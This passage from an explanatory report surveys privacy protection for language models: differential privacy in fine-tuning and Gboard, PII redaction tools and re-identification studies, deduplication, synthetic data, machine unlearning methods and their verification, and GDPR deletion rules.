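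The private models stated fewer correct facts than the ordinary one, probably because noise flattens a model's predictions. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning spread probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong names and dates more likely. A company could easily miss this problem, because the private models often predicted the text of the articles better on average than the ordinary model did. Fine-tuning with DP did little harm to GPT-J's recall of earlier facts, so the problem was mainly in learning new ones.

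In another experiment, they taught the much smaller GPT-2 invented facts such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without DP, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none, not even those that appeared 60 times in each pass. The experiment used only 30 facts, which left very little data to outweigh the noise, so its thresholds shouldn't be applied to web-scale training. VaultGemma did learn some facts at an ε of 2. But a company fine-tuning on a small set of product manuals and support chats could well have the same problem as the GPT-2 experiment. It would probably do better to keep the facts in a searchable store, as Fin does with help articles, and use private training for tone and routine.

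### Protecting a person instead of a text

If Dana has written to the shop ten times, a guarantee that covers each message separately gives her little protection. User-level DP treats all of a user's data as a single unit. Sinha and McKenna say it would be a better choice than protecting sequences wherever the developer can match data to users. Such matching is impossible for most crawled web pages but easy for customer records.

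*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) describes two methods, both of which start by capping the number of examples from each user. The developer can then sample individual examples as before and add more noise, or sample whole users and include all of each chosen user's examples in the batch. In tests with a model of 350 million weights, sampling users worked better except on a dataset of news articles when the researchers wanted especially strong privacy or had little computing power. Both methods gave better results than the model without fine-tuning.

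If a shop's most talkative customer wrote 500 messages, the developer must add enough noise to hide all 500 unless it caps how many it keeps. A cap of three messages per customer requires much less noise but discards a lot of data. For the method that samples examples, Ganesh and Charles found that the median number of examples per user was a good cap. They also proved that ε grows almost in proportion to the cap, whereas earlier calculations had suggested exponential growth.

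User-level DP is hard to combine with the common practice of stripping identifiers before training, because the developer has to keep at least a code for each customer to know which messages came from the same person. The guarantee for Dana also covers only the messages she wrote. If her neighbor and two delivery drivers mention her address in their messages, it doesn't cover those, because they belong to other users.

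The best-established commercial use is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 20 models that suggest words and correct typing. The privacy guarantee covers all the data from one device, which for most purposes means one person. For seven models that rank possible words as people type, ε ranged from 5.13 to 9.56, with δ at 10⁻¹⁰. Google also required DP for all future Gboard language models.

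Phones take part in training only when they are charging and on Wi-Fi, so Google can't draw truly random batches. It uses a related algorithm, DP-FTRL, whose guarantee depends on how often each phone takes part and how long it waits between turns. Each round combined updates from at least 6,500 phones, and a timer blocked each phone for two to six days after it took part.

An ε of 9.56 could raise the insurer's 1 percent suspicion to 99 percent, so it is a very weak guarantee against membership inference. It is more useful against the danger people associate with a keyboard, that it will suggest a stranger's password or account number. A nine-digit number from one phone could become at most about 14,000 times as likely to be suggested as by chance, which is still only a one in 70,000 probability.

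The privacy protection reduced usefulness only slightly. For American English, the private next-word model was about as accurate as the ordinary network it replaced. In Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Portugal, private networks did clearly better than Google's earlier, simpler word-counting models. These networks have only a few million weights and can learn most of what they need from common phrases on millions of phones. Keeping a chatbot useful under differential privacy is much harder when it has to know rare facts.

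Smaller language communities got weaker protection because, with fewer phones available, each one had to take part in training more often. The Russian ranking model drew on an estimated 6.6 million devices and had the lowest ε, 5.13. The model for Portugal drew on about 830,000 and had the highest, 9.56, even though Google trained it for half as many rounds.

The guarantees have improved since. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested an English model trained on a new system that schedules each device's data more evenly. They report that privacy loss fell from 0.641 to 0.215 on another scale, called zCDP. The drop in ε is proportionally smaller, from about 8.3 to 4.7 with a standard conversion and a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. In a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast as before and changed the keyboard's suggestions about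 as often. The largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

Other developers may find private fine-tuning more practical than private pretraining. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a code-completion model whose training data may include a company's unpublished software.

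### Is a model private if its base is not?

Gboard's models also began with ordinary training on public web pages, which saved about 1,000 rounds of private training. With this approach, DP can appear to reduce accuracy very little. On ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, the best private model trained from scratch labeled 39.4 percent of images correctly at an ε of 8. A model first trained without DP on 4 billion web images reached 86.8 percent at an ε of 1, about as accurate as a model trained on ImageNet without DP.

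Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, think such results can mislead people. Their main example is a real person they call Peter W., whose phone number GPT-2 had memorized from the web. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on users' chats with an ε of 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. Peter types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully tell him that its guarantee holds, because the guarantee covers only the chats and his number came from a document he had submitted to the government years earlier.

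Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can do further harm with a detail that is already online, because it can spread the detail far beyond the place where someone posted it. They add that people often don't know what is online about them. For example, GPT-2 trained on a chat-room conversation whose participants probably didn't know it was recorded. Few people would expect "private" to mean that only the second of two training stages was private. The company could solve part of the problem by explaining its guarantee more clearly, but that wouldn't protect Peter's number.

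They also doubt that the test results carry over to sensitive data. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and then "privately" learn CIFAR-10, although every category in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet. Some treated a Google collection of 4 billion images as public and ImageNet as private, even though any researcher can download ImageNet and outsiders can't get Google's collection. Hospital records may have much less in common with web data. Later work weakened this objection somewhat by coming close to the accuracy of non-private training on medical images, but it didn't measure how much the public pretraining contributed.

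Their last concern is that the most accurate private models are too big to run on a phone. A company using such a model might protect the people in its training data with DP but require every user to send messages to its servers. Smaller models have improved much since 2022, so this is less of a problem for simple tasks.

VaultGemma directly addresses the main objection, and its technical report cites Tramèr and colleagues in warning that private fine-tuning alone can create "a false sense of security". If Peter's number had appeared in one sequence of VaultGemma's training data, the guarantee would have covered it. The protection is not quite complete, because Google built the model's vocabulary of tokens without DP, and a number copied across many pages would still get little protection. Private training also weakens the model, which answers about a quarter as many trivia questions as its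 ordinary counterpart.

A company that fine-tunes VaultGemma on its own records would have to use DP again, because the original guarantee doesn't cover new data. A company that starts from an ordinary open-weight model, as Intercom does, could use DP to protect Dana's support messages, but it couldn't afterwards protect the old web page with her address that the base model had already been trained on.

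## Filtering, deduplication and synthetic data

A developer can keep Dana's old address out of a base model by deleting it from the data before training starts. OpenAI, Intercom and Meta all clean their data in a similar way. Cleaning adds no noise to training, but it protects only the details that the developer's tools recognize.

### What detectors find and miss

The simplest detectors search for patterns. A rule for card numbers might look for 16 digits and use the card industry's formula to check the last digit against the others. Names have no fixed pattern, so other detectors use a small neural network to label each word as part of a name, a place or neither, based on the words around it. Microsoft's Presidio, which Intercom uses, combines both methods. Some developers now use a general language model instead.

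OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model for redacting personal data from text. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) gives the release date as April 22 and mentions training data among the model's uses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text*, the model doesn't guarantee legally valid anonymization, and OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive material.

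Dana's message to the shop is harder to filter than it looks because it gives only the last four digits of her card. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 machine-written records in 25 languages. Presidio found 23 percent of details written out in full but only 2 percent of partial ones, such as initials or the end of an account number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84 percent of the partial ones. For the most sensitive categories, including health and religion, Presidio found 7 percent and Claude 77 percent. A company can add its own rules to Presidio, and Intercom may have one for card endings, but the default settings would quite possibly leave Dana's digits in.

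Detectors can also fail on text that differs from what they were trained on. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a network trained on one set of medical records found 39 percent of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while tools that look names up in a dictionary found 97 percent.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured whether people could still be identified from anonymized text, which a count of removed details doesn't show. They generated texts about people with unusual combinations of traits, ran them through anonymization tools, and used GPT-4.1 to infer the missing details. They counted a person as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to match fewer than five people in the US.

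When the texts stated details in the usual form, GPT-4.1 re-identified 44 percent of people after redaction, averaged across the tools. When the details had unusual spellings or formats, it re-identified 69 percent. When the texts only hinted at the details, redaction only reduced the rate from 32 to 28 percent. These rates would be lower for people with more common traits.

Presidio did much worse outside English. On one set of texts, the re-identification rate was 48 percent in English, 88 percent in Spanish and 86 percent in Chinese. Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, repeated the test with Malaysian names, addresses and identity numbers:

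| Tool | Re-identified, Malaysian English (usual / unusual form) | Re-identified, Malay (usual / unusual form) | Wording preserved, English / Malay (1 = unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 91% | 100% / 96% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Presidio | 40% / 50% | 52% / 28% | 0.82 / 0.17 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 18% / 59% | 42% / 83% | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with a redaction prompt | 21% / 24% | 20% / 37% | 0.94 / 0.92 |

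Presidio's 28 percent is misleading because the tool deleted most of the Malay text. Privacy Filter kept the text readable but left most of the people identifiable. A company that relies on either tool will expose its Malay-speaking customers or lose much of what they wrote, which leaves its product less to learn from. Claude did better than both, but language models cost more to run, and hospitals are often not allowed to send patient notes to an outside service.

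### A medical note that stays identifiable

In the United States, a hospital can de-identify records under the Safe Harbor rule by removing 18 categories of identifier, including names, phone numbers and exact dates. Suppose Dana has a son, and his clinic writes:

"Larkfield Clinic saw Theo Whitlock, age 6, on March 3, 2026. He has retinoblastoma in both eyes, inherited from his mother Dana, a ferry pilot. The phone number is 555-0142."

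A typical tool might turn this into:

"[NAME], age 6, seen at Larkfield Clinic in 2026. Retinoblastoma in both eyes, inherited from his mother [NAME], a ferry pilot. Phone [NUMBER]."

Retinoblastoma is a rare childhood eye cancer. With invented but plausible numbers, the remaining details narrow the possibilities like this:

| Details known | Children who fit |
|---|---|
| Treated for eye cancer at Larkfield in 2026 | 200 |
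| Also aged 6 | 25 |
| Also affected in both eyes | 6 |
| Also has a mother who pilots a ferry | 1 |

A neighbor who knows that the ferry pilot's son had eye cancer can recognize Theo in the note and learn that Dana carries the inherited mutation. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) warns of the same problem in children's cancer records, where a named facility, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date can together identify a patient. Facility names aren't among the listed categories, though the paper argues that the rule's catch-all clause covers them.

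The hospital could replace the diagnosis with "eye cancer" and the clinic with "a hospital", and leave out Dana's job. The note would then fit many more children, but a model trained on it would learn nothing about retinoblastoma in both eyes. If the illness were common, the hospital could have kept the diagnosis. Patients with rare conditions are the hardest to protect without losing the information that makes their records useful.

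*TIDE 2.0* (2026) presents software that replaces identifiers with realistic invented ones and keeps them consistent across a patient's notes. This makes the notes easier to read, but giving Dana a false name wouldn't hide her job. Language models can rewrite clues like her job, but according to *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), they sometimes change clinically relevant facts.

Krčo and colleagues also tested a method in which one model repeatedly rewrites a text while another tries to identify the person. When the researchers specified exactly which kinds of detail to hide, the re-identification rate for details in the usual form was 2 percent, compared with 56 percent when they used Presidio's standard list. The lower rate depends on knowing which details to list, and few hospitals would think to include a mother's occupation.

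### What the CommonPool filter left behind

CommonPool is a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions, collected from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2022. Its creators removed sexual and toxic material and set the download program to blur faces. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions about 2.2 million times.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined a random 0.1 percent of CommonPool, or 12.8 million samples. To test the dataset's face blurring, they ran a second face detector on 100,000 of the images. It reported faces in 1,445 images where CommonPool's own detector had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and confirmed real human faces in 854. At that rate, the full dataset has about 109 million images that contain faces but in which its detector found none (the researchers'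 range is 100 to 119 million).

Most of these faces are very small, so many would be hard to recognize. The true number of missed faces is probably higher, because the second detector misses some too. CommonPool's creators had measured their detector's recall at about 91 percent. At that rate it misses about 9 percent of faces, which is a large number across billions of images.

Hong and colleagues also found credit cards, passports, driver's licenses and children's birth certificates. They estimate that the full dataset has at least 136,000 images of résumés belonging to people they could match to a public profile, such as one on LinkedIn. Some of the résumés gave the person's disabilities, religion or criminal record, or their children's dates of birth.

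The search for résumés also shows roughly how much work human review takes. A keyword search produced 3,634 images that the researchers could download. They inspected these, judged 805 to be legible and apparently genuine, and matched 168 to real people. The same search across all of CommonPool would produce about 3.6 million images to check, for just one type of document. The researchers couldn't use Presidio to automate the checking because it flagged random strings of digits as bank accounts and identity numbers.

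Reviewers don't always agree either. Two people who checked Vats and colleagues' labels agreed on how sensitive a detail was about 90 percent of the time, but much of that agreement could have been due to chance.

It is unclear which commercial products, if any, trained on CommonPool. The audit is strong evidence about a widely used, lightly filtered dataset, but weaker evidence about companies that clean their data more thoroughly and don't let outsiders inspect it.

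### Removing duplicates

Deduplication reduces memorization without anyone having to decide what is personal. A program uses a sorted index like OLMoTrace's to find repeated passages, then deletes the extra copies.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how repetition in the training data affects how often models reproduce it. They generated large amounts of text from models with up to 1.5 billion weights and counted how often passages from the training data appeared in it. A passage that occurred ten times in the data appeared about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once, compared with ten times as often if output were proportional to frequency.

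Researchers compared two models of the same size, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with exact repeats of 50 tokens or more removed. Removing repeats is a fairly simple step, but in a million samples from each model, the second reproduced only about a twentieth as much training data as the first.

But a home address is much shorter than 50 tokens. If dozens of people-search sites list Dana's address, each with different text around it, this kind of deduplication leaves every copy in place. A lower limit would catch the address, but also many ordinary phrases. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) itself says the method isn't enough to remove passwords and medical records.

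Later work also found that models can leak details that occur only once. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses from Enron into Wikipedia text, once each, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on that text for three epochs. They extracted 57 addresses when the data included half of them and 283 when it included them all.

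In 177 cases, an address became extractable only after the model had trained on later text with similar names. When the researchers removed the text with overlapping names and repeated that part of the training, only ten of the addresses could still be extracted. Deduplication couldn't have prevented this, because the addresses were all different. A developer that tests a model for leaks therefore has to test it again after fine-tuning, and include the data from earlier stages.

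*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) points out that deduplication offers no formal guarantee. It also cites work in which attackers reconstructed redacted details from the surrounding context with high accuracy.

### The privacy onion effect

A developer might instead run a privacy audit, delete the records that are easiest to attack, and retrain. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tried this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* on the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10. They used the likelihood-ratio attack, which judges whether a photograph was in the training data. When set to wrongly flag one in 10,000 photographs that were not in the training data, the attack correctly identified 1.5 percent of the training photographs.

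The 5,000 most exposed photographs accounted for most of the attack's success. The attack identified only 0.1 percent of the other 45,000, so the researchers expected that rate after deleting the 5,000 and retraining. The actual rate was 0.6 percent, because the deletion exposed photographs that had been fairly safe.

Deleting 5,000 random photographs had almost no effect on the attack, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. The most likely explanation is that unusual examples hide others that resemble them. Once the strangest picture of a frog is gone, the second strangest stands out. Deleting ten carefully chosen photographs raised the attack's accuracy on one other photograph from 66 to 81 percent.

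Borkar and colleagues found the same effect in language models. They extracted email addresses from a fine-tuned model, deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the base model again and repeated the same prompts. The retrained model produced addresses that the first one had not. The prompts stopped producing new addresses only after four rounds, and other prompts might still have worked. Retraining on the unchanged data exposed fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the result.

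Deleting exposed records still protects the people whose records are gone, and in the CIFAR-10 experiment it more than halved the attack's success. But the audit that guided the deletion doesn't apply to the retrained model, so someone whose record passed the audit may now be at risk.

### Synthetic records

A company can also train its product only on synthetic records. It trains a generator on the real records, then trains the product on the generator's output. The shop could fine-tune a language model on its support messages and use it to generate a million fictional complaints.

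But the generator is also a trained network and may have memorized some of the messages. Generating a million messages amounts to a million attempts at extraction. If each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of reproducing Dana's message, the synthetic data will include about ten copies of it. The product would then train on ten copies of a message that appeared only once in the real data, and Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest this could make the product much more likely to reproduce it.

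The shop could delete synthetic messages that closely match real ones. This would catch exact copies but not a reworded story about a ferry pilot's son. *RAT-Bench* provides a harmless example of how invented text can describe a real person. GPT-4.1 wrote its texts and the names are made up, but traits such as state, occupation and marital status came from individual records in a public US census sample, chosen because their traits would probably single someone out.

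Training the generator with differential privacy (DP) solves much of this problem. DP limits how much any one record can influence the generator, a limit that ordinary training doesn't provide. It covers everything the generator produces, however many messages the shop requests, as long as the generator doesn't use the real messages again.

Noor and colleagues tested fine-tuned language models, which a company could use to generate synthetic data. Private training stopped the leaks they tested for but made some models much less accurate. But they attacked the models directly and didn't measure how much training data would reach a synthetic dataset.

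Krčo and colleagues describe earlier results for synthetic text generated with DP as promising in simple settings, though they note that the method needs many documents. A shop with a million routine complaints could probably get useful synthetic ones, but a hospital with 40 notes on a rare cancer probably couldn't, because DP hides whatever only a few records have in common. Models trained with DP also tend to make up facts where they haven't learned the real ones, and a product trained on their output could learn the errors.

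Tables are easier to synthesize than text. For their Malaysian test, Chew and colleagues started with more than 400,000 records from the 2000 census and used PrivBayes to produce 400,000 synthetic records at an ε of 5, a fairly weak guarantee against membership inference. PrivBayes estimates, with added noise, how the columns of a table depend on one another and then draws new rows. The terms of use for the census data didn't allow the researchers to publish even the synthetic records.

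## Deletion requests and machine unlearning

Filtering and differential privacy help only if a developer uses them before or during training, and people often ask for deletion long afterwards. Suppose Dana Whitlock writes to the shop a year after her missing parcel and asks it to delete everything about her. The shop forwards her request to the company that trained a support model on her message. That company might reply "We have deleted your data" after doing any of four things:

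| What the company does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Erases the source record | The chat logs and training files no longer contain her message | Every model already trained on it |
| Excludes the record from future training | Later models don't train on it | The current models |
| Suppresses it in outputs | The product is less likely to repeat it | Its traces in the weights |
| Removes its influence from the weights | The model behaves as if it had never trained on the message | Anything the model learned about her from other records |

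Machine unlearning originally meant removing a record's influence from the weights, ideally without retraining the whole model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that researchers now also use the term for output suppression, although removal and suppression serve different purposes.

Removing data doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce something similar. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were people's own photographs of Mickey. Similarly, a model retrained without Dana's medical record might still infer her illness from similar patients if somebody typed her age and address into the prompt. Suppression blocks the output, but the message may still be in the weights if someone gets around the filter.

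Before the company can do any of this, it has to find the record, and training files are rarely sorted by person. It also has to decide what counts as Dana's data. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's pictures should cover family photos, or photos that show the person only in the background. A neighbor's message that mentions Dana's address raises the same question.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

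Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define unlearning by comparing probabilities, much as differential privacy does. Let *M* be the training procedure, *d* the data with Dana's record, *d*⁻ the data without it, and *U* the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for any set of results *S*:

Pr[*U*(*M*(*d*)) ∈ *S*] = Pr[*M*(*d*⁻) ∈ *S*]

Retraining a model from scratch without the deleted record meets the definition of exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning aims for a model similar to a retrained one. Some approximate methods come with a proof that they are about as likely as retraining to produce any given model, but most methods for chatbots have no such proof.

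Differential privacy (DP) isn't exact unlearning, because it limits a record's influence on the model without reducing it to zero. But when ε is small, that influence is very small, and some researchers think this is enough. In *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, Shrishak suggests a compromise in which the company erases each source record on request, keeps using the model trained with DP, and retrains it once many requests have accumulated. Retraining at that point makes sense because the privacy guarantee weakens as deletions add up. If ε is 0.1 for one record, the limit for 50 deleted records together is an ε of 5.

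### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a way to train that makes exact unlearning cheaper. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The company divides its data into shards and puts each record in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
3. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. To classify something, it runs all the models and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote.
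5. To delete a record, it retrains only the model for that shard, starting from the last copy saved before the record's slice.

With 20 shards, one deletion requires retraining at most one twentieth of the ensemble. If Dana's message is in slice 30 of 50, the company can also keep the training it did on the first 29 slices.

The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If a company handles *K* requests together and they fall at random among *S* shards, the expected share of shards it must retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*. The table compares this share for 20 shards with the speed-ups Bourtoule and colleagues measured, which also include the benefit of slices.

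| Requests | Expected share of shards to retrain | Measured speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – | – |
| 8 (shopping records) | 34% | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| 18 (photographs of house numbers) | 60% | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| 39 (ImageNet photographs) | 86% | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |
| 60 | 95% | – | – |

Sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard, or 60 requests here. Copies of a record have the same effect as extra requests. If Dana's address is on 60 web pages scattered randomly across the shards, deleting it takes almost as much work as retraining everything. A company can reduce this problem by keeping each person's records together when it knows whose they are. It can also put the records of people who are likely to request deletion in the same few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a version of this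 for a company operating in countries with different privacy laws.

Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which matters most for hard tasks. On ImageNet, starting from an already trained model reduced the accuracy loss to about 2 points. But sharding then makes deletion easier only for data from the second stage of training, and it can't remove anything from the starting model.

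SISA also has to be in place from the beginning, because, as Bogen and colleagues note, developers cannot convert an existing large language model to it. A developer that planned ahead would still have to train 20 chatbots and run all of them for every reply. The method is more realistic for small classifiers, such as the one a support system uses to determine whether to call in a human.

### Changing a finished model

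Approximate methods start from a model that a company trained in the ordinary way. There are several approaches:

- **Gradient ascent** runs training backwards on the records to be deleted. Instead of subtracting the gradient of the loss, each step adds it, *w* ← *w* + η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, so the model gets worse at predicting those records. Most versions combine this with ordinary training on other data, because gradient ascent alone can damage the whole model.
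- **Influence-based methods** estimate how the weights would have turned out without the record and shift them by that amount. They use the same influence functions that researchers use to trace an output to its sources.
- **Relabeling** trains the model on deliberately wrong answers for the deleted records. One version, SalUn, first identifies the weights that matter most for those records and changes only them.
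- **Rollback** requires the developer to store its weight updates during training. To delete Dana's message, it subtracts the updates from the batches that included her message. This takes a lot of storage, and it doesn't recreate the model that training without her would have produced, because every later update depended on the earlier ones.

All of these require far fewer resources than retraining a large model. But repeated deletions can ruin a model. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) report in *Models in the dark* that performance may decline exponentially as a company removes more data. Shrishak warns that deletions can also affect minorities more, so a company should check accuracy for each group afterwards.

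### How to fake a deletion

Researchers usually test unlearning by checking whether the model now does badly on the deleted records, whether it still does well on the rest, and whether membership inference no longer identifies the deleted records as training data.

Shrishak objects that membership inference may have failed before the deletion too. This is likely for a message like Dana's if a large model was trained on it only once, since even strong attacks do little better than guessing on single texts. A company that ignored her request might therefore pass the test.

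A dishonest company can pass verification even when its original model would have failed. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built two such deceptions for image classifiers in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*. The first was for requests to delete every picture of one category or person. They retrained only the classifier's last layer to give confused answers about those pictures.

For requests to delete individual pictures, the researchers left the model unchanged. A small program recognized the pictures on the deletion list and returned answers that the model had given for similar pictures outside its training data. The researchers tried three kinds of check, including the likelihood-ratio attack. On average, fake deletions passed the checks 97.0 percent of the time for a whole category and 97.7 percent of the time for individual pictures.

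Their proposed remedy is to compare what happens inside the model before and after the deletion. An auditor runs the deleted pictures through both versions and measures four things:

- whether different units in the network now respond most strongly;
- how far the network's internal description of each picture has moved;
- whether the pictures it treats as most similar are still the same ones;
- whether the picture still fits in well with others of its kind.

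The auditor also runs an equal number of pictures that the company was allowed to keep, for comparison, because any further training changes a model somewhat. The audit accepts the deletion only if at least two of the four measures changed more for the deleted pictures than chance would explain. It accepted 98.9 percent of real deletions of a category and 94.9 percent of real deletions of individual pictures, and it rejected more than 99 percent of fake deletions.

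These impressive results come from easier cases than Dana's. In the main experiments on individual pictures, Zhou and colleagues deleted 10 percent of the training data at once, which should leave a much clearer trace than deleting one support message among millions. Even when they deleted only three quarters of the requested pictures, the result still passed the audit 65 percent of the time.

The auditor doesn't need to see the weights, but must run both versions of the model in a system that reveals their internal activity. The method assumes this system can be trusted, and it doesn't check that customers get the version the auditor tested. It has been tried only on image classifiers, and Zhou and colleagues leave text generators to future work.

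### Deleted facts that return after compression

Even an honest company may test one version of a model and sell another. Developers often compress a finished model by storing each weight in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16, which saves memory and makes the model faster. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested whether deleted data stays deleted after this compression. They applied seven unlearning methods to 400 questions and answers about invented authors, using a language model with 8 billion weights.

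Three of the methods barely removed the facts in the first place. The other four seemed to work until the researchers simulated 4-bit compression:

| Method | Accuracy on deleted facts before compression | After 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.262 |
| SCRUB | 0.037 | 0.212 |
| GradDiff | 0.008 | 0.151 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.051 |

The models that had failed to unlearn scored around 0.6, so compression brought back only part of what the other methods had hidden. Khan and Sohel think this recovery happens because gradient ascent leaves the weights at a point where small changes strongly affect the deleted facts. Rounding to 4 bits moves the weights far enough to undo some of the unlearning.

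The paper calls 8-bit compression harmless because every method scored 0.000 after it. But the three methods that hadn't removed the facts also scored 0.000, so the 8-bit test may have been faulty.

The 4-bit result is also narrow. The unlearning changed only a small set of added weights, 0.3 percent of the total, and the researchers rounded those. When they merged the added weights into the main model and then compressed it to 4 bits, the deleted facts did not come back, but they cite separate work that found a similar problem in merged models compressed another way. An auditor should therefore test the compressed version that customers use.

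Khan and Sohel's own method kept the score on deleted facts at 0.044 after compression. However, the model scored only 0.045 on the facts it was supposed to keep, compared with more than 0.5 for the four methods in the table. It had lost nearly everything about the other authors too, so the method is hardly usable for deletion.

Their membership tests suggest another problem. After successful unlearning, an attack should do no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC was 0.000 for all four methods in the table. Taken literally, this means the model did worse on every deleted text than on any outside text, so an attacker could identify the deleted texts by looking for those on which it did unusually badly.

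### One person's deletion can expose another

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that deletion can also harm people who didn't ask for it, even with perfect retraining. Its simplest example uses a median. Suppose a shop has given five customers refunds of $20, $35, $50, $80 and $200, and publishes the median, $50. The customer with the $200 refund asks for deletion, and the shop recalculates the median from the remaining four. If it uses the lower of the two middle values, the new median is $35, which is another customer's refund.

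A median reveals somebody's exact value from the start, so the problem could lie in the choice of statistic. Cohen and colleagues therefore give an example in which the first release can be private. A company counts the customer numbers whose number of occurrences in its data leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. It publishes this count with a little noise added, which is enough to satisfy differential privacy for a single release.

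An attacker has planted copies of every customer number, always in multiples of three. To find out whether Dana is in the data, the attacker asks the company to delete two of the planted copies of her number. If the real data don't include her, dividing the number of remaining copies by three leaves a remainder of 1, and the published total stays the same. If they do include her, the remainder is 2 and the total rises by one. The noise hides a change that small, but the attacker can test many customers at once, repeat this with different groups and combine the answers.

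This version needs many planted records. Cohen and colleagues prove that for another task of this kind, an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset. A company can therefore fully follow the accepted standard for deletion and still expose its remaining customers. The tasks are artificial, so the proof doesn't show that a chatbot would leak data in this way.

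A more ordinary attack compares a model's answers before and after a deletion. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) applies it to image classifiers. After unlearning, a classifier's confidence usually changes little for pictures still in the training data, because it has memorized them, and more for pictures it never trained on. The attacker subtracts the old confidence from the new and uses the difference to judge whether a picture is among the remaining training data. Anyone who requests a deletion could do this if they saved some of the model's answers beforehand and knew how the company trained the model and carried out the deletion.

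The same kind of comparison can reveal the deleted records, and Grasshoff and colleagues cite work that reconstructed them with high confidence. Retraining can also expose people without any comparison. In the privacy onion effect, deleting the most exposed records made other records easier to identify.

A company that has not published its model's weights could make it harder to compare the old and new versions by processing many deletions at once, combining them with other updates, and withdrawing the old version.

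### What European law requires

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can require a company to erase their personal data in certain cases, for example if the company processed the data unlawfully. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complex requests. The right covers training files and also the model, unless the model is legally anonymous.

France's data protection regulator, CNIL, recommends in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that companies tell people whether they are applying a request to the training data, the model or both. This would prevent a vague reply like the one Dana might get. If a company can't find someone's data, the person may supply more information, such as a username or the address of a web page. For a chatbot, the person can send the company prompts that seem to make the chatbot reveal the data.

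CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy and allows companies to do it periodically, so that one run covers many requests. Until the next retraining, or if retraining would be disproportionate, a company can use filters that people can't easily get around. CNIL prefers that these filters block personal data in general rather than use a list of everyone who has objected, because such a list needs protection itself and may make those people easier to identify.

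Whether a company can refuse a deletion request depends on the sensitivity of the data and the cost of removing them. In CNIL's examples, a developer may in principle refuse to remove a public figure from a large language model that correctly describes the person's job, but a company must in principle offer a solution if its insurance model reveals the settlement of a private person's claim.

Grasshoff and colleagues quote legal scholars who argue that Article 17 entitles people to full retraining despite its cost, since no other method has a proven guarantee. In an expert report that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published in 2025, Shrishak similarly describes retraining as the effective way to implement the right, but accepts that large models may need alternatives. The report gives his views and is not the EDPB's official position.

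CNIL accepts that companies generally can't identify all of one person's data inside a model, and Grasshoff and colleagues also think a company might use this to refuse almost any deletion request. Even a successful request may change only one company's model. If Dana's address came from an open-weight base model, the support company can retrain its own version, but the base model and everyone else's versions of it stay the same.

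### Orders to destroy a model

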